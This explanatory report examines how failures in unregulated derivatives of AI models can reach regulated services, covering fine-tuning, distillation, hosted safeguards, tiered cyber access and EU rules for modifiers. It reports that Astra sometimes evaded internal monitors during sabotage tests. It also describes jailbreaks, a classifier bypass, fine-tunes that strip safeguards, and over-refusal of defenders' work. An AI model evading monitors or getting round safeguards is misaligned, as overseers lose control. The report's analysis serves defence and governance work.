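# Containing failures from unregulated derivatives of regulated AI models

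## Base models, derivatives and the routes by which failure can spread

A derivative of an AI model is a second model that someone makes by altering the first model's weights or by training on its outputs. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and change it. People make derivatives because they want a model that suits their trade or fits on a cheaper computer, and because adapting an existing base model costs far less than training a new one.

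Some providers also offer their base models as commercial services, and the law requires these providers to assess and reduce the risks. These duties usually do not cover derivatives, because other people make and host them. A provider can therefore comply fully with the law while thousands of derivatives of its model circulate outside its control. If one of them fails, the provider's ability to protect its own service depends first on how the two models are related.

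### How one model becomes another

A hypothetical pharmacy chain wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. It cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so it starts from someone else's.

The most direct method is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. The chain collects several thousand answers written by its pharmacists, continues the base model's training on them, and ends up with a complete new set of weights that differs very little from the old one. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that detects a model's parentage by comparing weights. It puts the similarity between typical fine-tunes of one base at 0.99 or higher, on a scale where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003 in one of the paper's tests.

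If full fine-tuning is too expensive, the chain can train an adapter, a small file that modifies the base model's behaviour when the two are loaded together. The base model's weights stay unchanged, and the adapter is useless without them. The chain can also quantize the resulting model, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the assistant runs on an ordinary shop computer.

Merging needs no further training at all. Suppose that a stranger has published a fine-tune of the same base that handles Spanish well. The chain can average the two sets of weights, number by number:

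merged weight = α × (pharmacy weight) + (1 − α) × (Spanish weight)

If α, the pharmacy model's share of the merge, is 0.6, a weight of 0.20 in that model and 0.30 in the Spanish one becomes 0.24 in the merged model. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, every mainstream merging method is close to such a weighted mix. The merged model has two parent models, whose developers may never have heard of each other.

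Distillation trains a smaller model on a large model's answers to many thousands of questions. This passes on the large model's behaviour but not its weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir treat distillation as undetectable by any method that compares weights.

The chain may also choose not to hold a model. Its software can instead send each customer's question to a model running on the provider's computers, through an interface called an API. Using an API creates no derivative, but distillers collect a model's outputs through APIs, and relay services, which are unauthorised intermediaries, resell access to them.

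### Three ways of supplying a model

How much control a developer keeps depends on how it supplies the model. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also distributes them to businesses through its own cloud. The pharmacy chain could rent such a model or download it. On a hosted service, the developer can add safeguards outside the weights, such as filters on questions and answers and monitoring for misuse. A downloaded copy reliably carries only the training inside the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch off any filter shipped beside the weights. The developer also cannot take back a downloaded copy. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April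 2025, the company reverted to an earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose published weights had over 3 million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote.

A closed model gives the chain less freedom. The provider keeps the weights and sells access through an API, often with a hosted fine-tuning service. The chain uploads its pharmacists' answers, and the provider trains the altered copy and keeps it on its own machines. If the chain, or someone posing as it, uses that service to strip out safeguards, the provider can detect the attempt and revoke access (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Many closed models also reach customers through cloud partners, which offer the model on their own platforms. Monitoring then depends partly on what the provider and the partner have agreed to share.

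In the third arrangement, the two models share no weights. Another company has trained its own model on the original model's outputs, perhaps without permission, and decides how to supply it. The original provider cannot patch or withdraw that model and may not know it exists. A single developer can be involved in all three arrangements at once. OpenAI, for example, has both closed and open-weight models, and another company could have trained a model on the outputs of either.

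### How large the families are

Nobody has a full count of derivatives. The best evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, where uploaders can record which model theirs was derived from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models there. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 as of 28 February 2026, and *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) put the number at more than 3 million that September.

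These totals exaggerate the number of models that matter. Wu and colleagues removed repositories less than six months old, those smaller than 300 MiB and those with fewer than two "likes" from users, and had 66,909 left. These filters are too strict for counting models in use, since the size limit also removes many adapters, but the result suggests that many repositories attract little attention.

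Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent figures on the family relationships between models in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They collected the records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and could place 685,139 of them in a network of parents and children. The network contains 61,386 base models, 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized copies and 14,455 merges. These add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because some models fall under two types. There are about ten recorded derivatives per base model on average, but most models have few descendants or none, and a small minority have a great many.

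Laufer and colleagues traced a modest family of 146 derivatives from IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. The base model had eighteen direct derivatives, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own. Most families spread in this way, broadly from one popular ancestor, although some lines run to nearly 40 generations. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 7% of downloads go to models two or more generations removed from a base model.

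Hugging Face's report of August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, attributes 151,448 derivatives to Qwen and 82,506 to Google's models, two of the largest families, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing each day. Rai reports that Alibaba's own figure for Qwen is more than 300,000. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, compares the two Qwen figures and notes that the lower one covers only Hugging Face. Copies on other platforms may explain the gap, but the higher number deserves some caution because it is a company's claim about its own success.

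All these counts depend on what uploaders choose to disclose. More than 60% of models on Hugging Face record no parent, according to earlier research that Bin Adil and Aamir cite, and private copies and most distilled models are missing from the family trees. The records also get worse with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the document that describes a model and its limits, is about twice as long as its child's. In about 15% of recorded parent-child pairs, the child has a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one, and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence. If the pharmacy chain picked a third-generation model for its assistant, it might know little about what the original developer had tested or forbidden.

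### From base to derivative, and back again

A failure in a base model can easily spread to its derivatives. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. One was a small classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, flagged because its file format can let hidden code run when someone loads the model. Developers had made 24 fine-tunes from it, and only four had moved to a safer format. The classifier also appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 public applications. Across the whole set, 136 flagged models had 419 recorded children, of which 43 were flagged themselves. That is a weak measure of inheritance, because a child can acquire its own flaw and scanners had not checked most of the classifier's fine-tunes. It also concerns unsafe files, so it is little evidence of whether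 derivatives inherit dangerous behaviour in the same way.

Derivatives may not inherit a base model's good properties. A developer tests one set of weights, and anyone who changes them has a model that the developer never tested. Toh and Jain conclude that evaluating a base model reveals little about its derivatives. Some makers remove safeguards deliberately, and Casper and colleagues mention thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically for this purpose.

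It is harder to explain how a failure could spread from a derivative back to the original model. Suppose the pharmacy chain fine-tunes its downloaded copy carelessly and the assistant starts recommending dangerous doses. The weights behind the developer's hosted service do not change, so the failure can reach that service only if something else connects the two. There are four plausible connections.

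One way failure can spread is that somebody finds a weakness in one version and exploits it in another. A person with the pharmacy assistant's weights can experiment on them unobserved for months, until they find wording that reliably defeats the safeguards. The same wording might then work on the hosted model. The close similarity between a base model and its fine-tunes makes this plausible but not certain, since the hosted service may have filters that the download lacks, and its provider can change them.

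Failures can also spread more slowly, through training data. The assistant's bad answers may end up on public web pages or in a shared dataset, and the developer may collect them when it trains its next model. The failure would then affect a future version of the service, but only if the answers pass any checks the developer applies to its data.

Failure can also spread through shared access. Suppose that the chain also has an account with the hosted service, and a contractor sells the account's credentials to a relay service. The relay's customers can now use the regulated model under the chain's name, and may be collecting its answers to train an unregulated one. To the provider, this looks like unusual activity by the pharmacy chain. If the provider closes the account, the chain's pharmacists lose access along with the relay's customers.

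The last route requires no technical connection. If a derivative harms a patient and newspapers name the base model, hospitals may cancel their contracts for the developer's hosted service, or a regulator may order the developer to suspend it pending an inquiry. Either could happen without proof that the hosted version shares the fault. Rai mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, which shows that authorities can interrupt a hosted service. But she counts the ban among export controls and does not connect it with any derivative, so it is not an example of this kind of spread.

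How a developer supplies its model affects which of these routes are open. Publishing the weights gives outsiders the best conditions for finding weaknesses. Keeping the weights closed removes that opportunity but makes the accounts and partners that everyone must go through more important. A distilled model resembles the original only in behaviour, and experiments are needed to show how far a weakness survives that kind of copying. Public reaction can follow in any of the three cases if people believe the models are related.

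### What "regulated" means

The kind of regulation determines what a regulator could suspend and on what grounds. A regulated deployment here means a model or service whose provider has legal duties to assess and reduce its risks. Certification would be stronger, because an independent body would examine a particular model against a published standard and attest that it passed.

The main Western rules for frontier models, the most capable of their time, have been of the first kind. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps), and places additional duties on its provider. The Act's conformity assessment procedure applies to AI systems in high-risk uses, not to general-purpose models as such. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations,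 but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither threshold leads to certification. Toh and Jain read such rules as governing what developers must do as capability rises, while leaving largely open who may have access to the resulting models. They propose that an independent evaluation body certify which level of access suits each system, but this is not current practice.

So a company that calls its frontier model "certified" under the AI Act is claiming too much. The difference between a certificate and a duty to manage risk also affects what a derivative's failure can put in doubt. A certificate would cover one set of weights, and plainly not the pharmacy chain's altered copy. The limits of a duty to manage risk are less clear, because one can ask whether the provider should have foreseen what the chain would do.

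People who accept all this still disagree about the remedy. Toh and Jain want tighter limits on access as models become more capable, with no public release of frontier weights. Others would place legal duties on whoever modifies or distributes a model. EU law already does this for modifiers whose changes are large enough to make them providers. A third group would keep weights open and prepare society for failures, partly because defenders need capable models too. Observer's *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down* (2026) quotes Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that his company had to rely on open models to defend itself after a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents.

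## The case for controlling access to the model

People who want providers to keep frontier weights to themselves point to the control that hosting gives a provider. Toh and Jain note that a provider running the model on its own machines can watch how customers use it, limit how many requests each one sends, investigate abuse, close accounts, update the safeguards and retire the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Supporters of this approach argue that because nobody can make every derivative safe, the best protection is to keep the most dangerous capabilities out of derivatives.

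Recent progress in AI models' hacking abilities has made this argument more pressing. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Someone who held Astra's weights could do this to a hospital network unobserved, whereas OpenAI can screen every request from someone who rents access to the model.

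### What happens to a request

Suppose the pharmacy chain rents a frontier model through an API. One of its programmers asks the model to find a security flaw in the chain's prescription website and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. She wants to prove the flaw is real so that her managers will pay to fix it. A thief who wanted the patients' records could send the same request.

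The provider's checks begin with the account. An ordinary account may need little more than a payment card, but OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes identity checks, limits on permitted uses and legal attestations for customers who want stronger cyber capabilities. Since 1 September individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that prevents anyone from logging in with only a stolen password. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers risky.

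The programmer's request then reaches a classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for signs of misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When one of these flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The cyber classifiers would probably flag the programmer's request, since they exist partly to stop people from producing exploits.

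If the classifier lets the request through, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to decline dangerous work. OpenAI tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, a large improvement on the 59% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused. About one request in twelve still got past this layer.

A classifier also checks the answer, since an innocent-looking question can produce dangerous code. OpenAI adds another monitor for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. This monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and stops the task if the model seems to be exceeding its authority. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

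The provider can still act after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through cloud partners, to detect attacks made up of many separate requests. It says it does not train models on this data and that it logs all human access to it. If the records showed that the programmer's account was being used to probe other companies' websites, the provider could suspend the account and cut off the attack.

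Anthropic calls this combination of layers defence in depth. If a model refuses 91.5% of attacks and a classifier stops 90% of the rest (an invented figure), fewer than 1% succeed. In practice, more would probably succeed, because the calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently, and a prompt that gets past one AI system may well get past another.

Tests of Fable 5 gave encouraging but incomplete results. A bug bounty paid outsiders to find faults, and they spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic doubts that anyone can entirely rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do much damage.

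Hosting matters most when a safeguard fails. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case write an exploit, despite its classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, which by its own measurements blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. US export controls had forced a suspension of Fable 5, and the new classifier was ready for every user when the model returned on 1 July. Because Anthropic hosts the model, customers did not have to install anything and could not keep the old version.

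### The safety margin

As a side effect of the repair, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic accepts these errors deliberately. A classifier has no access to a programmer's motives, and if it blocked only plainly harmful requests, a slight change of wording might get a harmful one through. Anthropic therefore has it also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls the safety margin. A weak jailbreak may get a user into this margin, which contains little of use to an attacker, without reaching the dangerous material beyond it.

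Anthropic puts the Amazon finding in this category. Every other model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. That is a good reason to think the bypass gave attackers nothing new, but Anthropic wants its product back on sale, so it is not a neutral judge of how serious the fault was.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a small margin affects far more honest users than attackers. Take an invented service that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

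harmful requests caught = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

harmful requests missed = 1,000 − 990 = 10

harmless requests blocked = 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980

The filter blocks about twenty harmless requests for every harmful one. If the provider relaxes it so that it wrongly flags only 0.9% of harmless requests but catches 97% of harmful ones, it blocks 8,991 harmless requests, less than half as many as before, but misses 30 harmful ones instead of 10. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the extra twenty could do. Missing twenty more requests for rude poems would matter little, but if one of the missed requests produced a working attack on a power grid, it would have been better to keep the stricter filter, even though it blocks about 11,000 more harmless requests.

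A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once, and Anthropic says its own have improved. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5.1, released in September, kept a wide margin but let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust as before. Users can see whether the model blocks them less often, but the claim about robustness is much harder to check because undetected attacks can't be counted.

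### Fewer safeguards for vetted customers

Even with a well-chosen margin, the chain's programmer doesn't get her exploit. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders were facing high refusal rates from frontier models by August 2026. Providers have responded with tiered access, which lets vetted customers work with fewer safeguards.

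Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. By 9 June it had decided that Fable 5's safeguards were good enough. It released Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned a separate programme for biologists, who would work without the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, since a vaccine researcher, for example, doesn't need to write exploits.

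The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two verification programmes through which organisations can apply for Mythos, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. According to Help Net Security, large customers can also use Mythos without applying through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks the repairs. The pharmacy chain could therefore use Mythos to inspect its website without getting open-ended access to the model.

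Most of Fable's users seem to lose little by comparison. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Mythos customers have to accept 30-day data retention by default. Anthropic is preparing an alternative that would run automated checks on records stored in the customer's own systems, which should help companies that cannot let a supplier keep their data.

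OpenAI divides access to its models more finely. The public version of Astra can review code for security but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first gave Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through Daybreak Blue, the tier it recommends to most security teams. Daybreak Red is for specialists who need models trained for work such as developing exploits.

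OpenAI compared these tiers on the previous generation of models using advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual filters on. Daybreak Blue removes the filters outside the model, but this raised the figure only to 2.0% because Sol's training still led it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol for Red customers, completed 95.0%. The test covered work for which OpenAI directs people to Red, so the low figure for Blue does not make that tier useless.

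GPT-5.6-Cyber is a derivative that OpenAI trained specifically to refuse less. Supporters of access control fear that strangers will make models like it from downloaded weights. OpenAI can offer the model because it keeps the weights on its own machines and knows who the customers are.

OpenAI introduced the newest model in this line, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The model went first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, with extra identity requirements and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI during high-risk work, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI says Daybreak now includes thousands of security professionals, and *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users of OpenAI's cyber models.

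At present, the providers largely decide who counts as a defender. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the security business, where access to the best model has become a competitive advantage. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive security as a critical source of revenue. It also reports that OpenAI declined to name its testers, so a small security firm that was refused access might never learn whether a rival had received it. Toh and Jain would put regulators rather than developers in charge of access. That would address part of this concern, but the regulators would have to be able to assess applicants quickly.

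### Hosted fine-tuning as a middle course

Some customers want to change the model as well as use it. If the pharmacy chain does this through hosted fine-tuning, the provider can check for problems at every stage. Before training, it can run a classifier over the chain's examples and reject any that teach harmful behaviour. Research that Toh and Jain cite has found that even harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training, so this will not catch everything. The provider can therefore also pause training at intervals and ask the model a fixed set of dangerous questions, to see whether it refuses less often than before. It can repeat the test on the finished model before the chain may use it, and then apply the usual filters and monitoring.

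Such screening can fail. Toh and Jain also cite an experiment by Zhan and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a closed model through its fine-tuning API. Even then, a provider that discovers the problem can shut down the altered model.

OpenAI is nonetheless closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations*. On 7 May 2026, it closed the platform to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July, it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. As of late 2026, active existing customers can still use the service and can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

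Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI has scheduled several groups of fine-tuned models, including versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. But once the platform closes, a pharmacy chain that can no longer customise a closed model may download an open one, and then no provider will screen its examples or monitor the result.

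### What control cannot reach

The main objection to controlling access is that it protects only the provider's own copy of the model. Anthropic's classifiers do not run on a downloaded Qwen model, and OpenAI cannot check the identity of someone who never uses its service. The controls may even help attackers by slowing down defenders. The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

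Supporters of access control reply that the most capable copy matters most. An attacker who cannot get Mythos has to use a weaker model, and may miss flaws that Mythos would find. A little evidence supports this. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found for a security firm were missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. The firm is unnamed and Anthropic sells the model, so the exact fraction deserves little weight. Still, a clearly stronger model would very likely find some bugs that the others missed.

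The same reasoning underlies a scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily other people could obtain it. A jailbreak that yields only what weaker, widely available models would provide scores low on the first measure, even if it embarrasses the provider.

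This reply also implies that the protection is temporary. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones but keep improving, and once they can do what Mythos 5.2 does now, restricting Mythos 5.2 will achieve very little. OpenAI justifies Daybreak by saying that defenders have less and less time to prepare. Access control therefore gives defenders time to find and fix flaws, and its value depends on how much time they get and how well they use it.

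That time will be shorter if others can copy the closed model's abilities from its answers. Anthropic gave Fable a classifier to detect distillation because it fears that competitors could train on Claude's outputs and release a nearly as capable model without adequate safeguards. Relay services can also pass on requests from people the provider would not have approved.

Controlling access more clearly benefits the regulated service itself. If someone experimenting on a derivative finds a jailbreak that also works on the hosted model, the provider can try to block it for every customer, as Anthropic did with the Amazon technique, provided it learns of the jailbreak in time. A developer that has published its weights can do the same for its hosted version, but attackers can keep using the downloaded copy to look for the next jailbreak.

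## The case for placing duties on those who modify and distribute models

Access controls do not apply to an open model that a pharmacy chain has downloaded and fine-tuned. If the resulting assistant starts recommending dangerous doses, supporters of downstream regulation would hold the chain responsible and place legal duties on it because its change created the danger.

The chain is also in the best position to notice the problem. It chose the training examples, it knows that customers will ask about medicines, and it can test the assistant on dosing questions before the public uses it. Alibaba, which developed Qwen, could not properly test every new derivative, even if their makers asked it to.

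In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg describe what could happen if only original providers had duties. A company fine-tunes one of the most capable models on hate speech, which produces a much more dangerous chatbot. The company has no duty to assess the risk because it isn't the original provider, and the original provider probably doesn't know about the change. The EU's rules for high-risk uses don't cover such a chatbot either, so nobody has to test it.

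Such a gap also weakens the rules for original providers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that a modifier can undo the safeguards a provider installed to meet its legal duties. The public is then no safer, even though the provider complied with the law. If the modifier had duties of its own, a regulator could act against it directly. This should also help protect the regulated service, since a regulator that can investigate the pharmacy chain has less reason to suspend the developer's hosted model while it looks for someone to hold responsible.

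Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model caused concrete harm. They suspect that some deepfakes were made with modified image models, but news reports rarely identify the model, and it is hard to prove that the harm depended on a particular modification.

### The European one-third mark

The EU already places duties on some modifiers by treating them as providers. The AI Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider, so the European Commission set out its own interpretation in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training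 compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train it.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission instead sets the cutoff for modifications at a third of a legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, so the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, the threshold is 10²³, so the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²².

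The Commission offers a formula for estimating the compute of many large language models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters here are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words that make up its training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would have taken

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

which puts the one-third mark at 2.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose the pharmacy chain fine-tunes this model on 10 million tokens, a generous allowance for several thousand answers from its pharmacists:

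6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The chain is below the threshold by a factor of about 500,000. To become a provider, it would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third as much text as the original developer used, because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out.

The rule is stricter for a modifier that can't work out how much compute was used to train the original model. This model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the law would not presume that it poses systemic risk, and the lower fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² operations would apply. The chain would reach that threshold after fine-tuning on about 80 billion tokens. Its actual fine-tune would still use only about one eight-thousandth of the threshold.

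The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Some developers may already use that much compute to refine their own models. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training, which follows the main training run, took 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1. If a separate company had done the post-training, it would have used two-thirds as much compute as the original training, well above the threshold.

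The one-third rule never applies to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that anything a provider does to its model after the main training run counts as further development of the same model. This includes work that others do on the provider's behalf. When a customer uses hosted fine-tuning, it can be less clear who modified the model. The Commission regards control over the weights as an important factor, so if the pharmacy chain uploads its examples and the provider keeps the altered weights, the provider may count as the modifier.

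A company that passes the threshold has to document only its modification. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. The duties are heavier if the base model poses systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

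The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not seem to have changed the rule on modifiers. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but its threshold for such models matches the 2025 text, and the firm mentions no new rule for modifiers.

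### Whether a cheap change can be significant

The compute used to modify a model is fairly easy to estimate but is a poor guide to how much the modification changes the model's risks. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on ways of improving a model after training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. People can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply while keeping most of its abilities.

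There is a good argument that someone who downloads a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, removes its refusal training with a short fine-tune and publishes the result becomes a provider. The Commission's underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. The one-third compute threshold is only indicative, and the Commission accepts that each case needs its own assessment. A model that once refused to help with biological weapons and now helps is more dangerous. Hacker and Holweg likewise conclude that removing safeguards by altering the weights is typically a substantial modification, however little compute it takes.

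But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Someone who stayed far below that figure could reasonably claim to have relied on this advice in concluding that they were not a provider.

The Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks because mitigation makes harm less likely, so removing a model's safeguards makes harm more likely again. A modifier could still argue that removing them adds no systemic risk, citing the Commission's guidelines. Under these, a provider cannot escape the systemic-risk rules by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission considers that the risk remains and still needs to be managed. The modifier's argument is unconvincing because safeguards can reduce a risk without eliminating it.

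The guidelines leave room to treat the removal of safeguards as significant for the most capable models, but very little room to do so for less capable ones. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 70-billion-parameter model falls below the 10²⁵ threshold, so unless the Commission had classified it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, a regulator would have to argue that removing its safeguards had changed its generality or capabilities. But removing them mainly changes which requests the model refuses.

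### Tests based on risk

Williams and colleagues propose a separate test for changes to safeguards. A modifier would have duties only if the base model was already regulated and the modifier had intentionally or knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way. A backstop would cover modifiers who had other reasons to believe they might have created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer against the modification, or evidence that the new model is much better at tasks in a dangerous field.

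Heavy use of compute could also bring a modifier under the backstop. Williams and colleagues suggest starting at 10% of the threshold that brings the original model under regulation. With the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that would be 10²⁴ operations, about 240,000 times what the pharmacy chain used. Most cases would therefore depend on the question about safeguards.

Modifiers covered by this test would have to register with an authority and explain what they had changed and why. They would also have to show either that the modification had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had contained the risk, perhaps by adding safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment. A modifier might be exempt if the original developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

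Williams and colleagues don't think governments should impose these duties yet. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and with rules that require original developers to consider how others might modify their models. A developer could test likely modifications, vet customers who want to fine-tune, and leave a margin in its safety assessment for improvements by others. This would keep the number of regulated companies small. However, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures would be impractical for open models, and that developers might respond by forbidding useful modifications. If modified models still caused enough harm, regulators would have a stronger case for regulating the modifiers.

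Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold but add consequence scanning, a structured assessment of what could go wrong. It comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible faults by severity, likely frequency and ease of detection. A modifier could then become a provider either by using a large amount of compute or by creating a major new risk.

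They apply this even to changes that don't alter the model's weights. A company that lets a model search its ordinary archives would usually have no new duties, but it might have some if the archives belonged to a nuclear oversight agency. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would rarely cause concern, but fine-tuning on news reports about crime might, because the model could learn to accuse real people falsely.

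The pharmacy chain shows why the choice of test matters. Suppose its fine-tuning weakened the safeguards by accident, as training on even harmless examples can. The chain would probably escape duties under the test that Williams and colleagues propose, since it did not know what it had done and had no particular reason to suspect it. Under Hacker and Holweg's test, it would have had to consider the possibility of a wrong dose before launch. Such an error would be severe and a customer might not notice it, so the chain could well become a provider. Their test offers more protection against carelessness, but it would require many more companies to examine their own work and leave more room for argument about the result.

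### Liability once harm has occurred

Courts can also hold modifiers responsible after harm occurs. The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI, and member states must bring it into national law by December 2026. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. That person is liable for defects in the part the modification affected.

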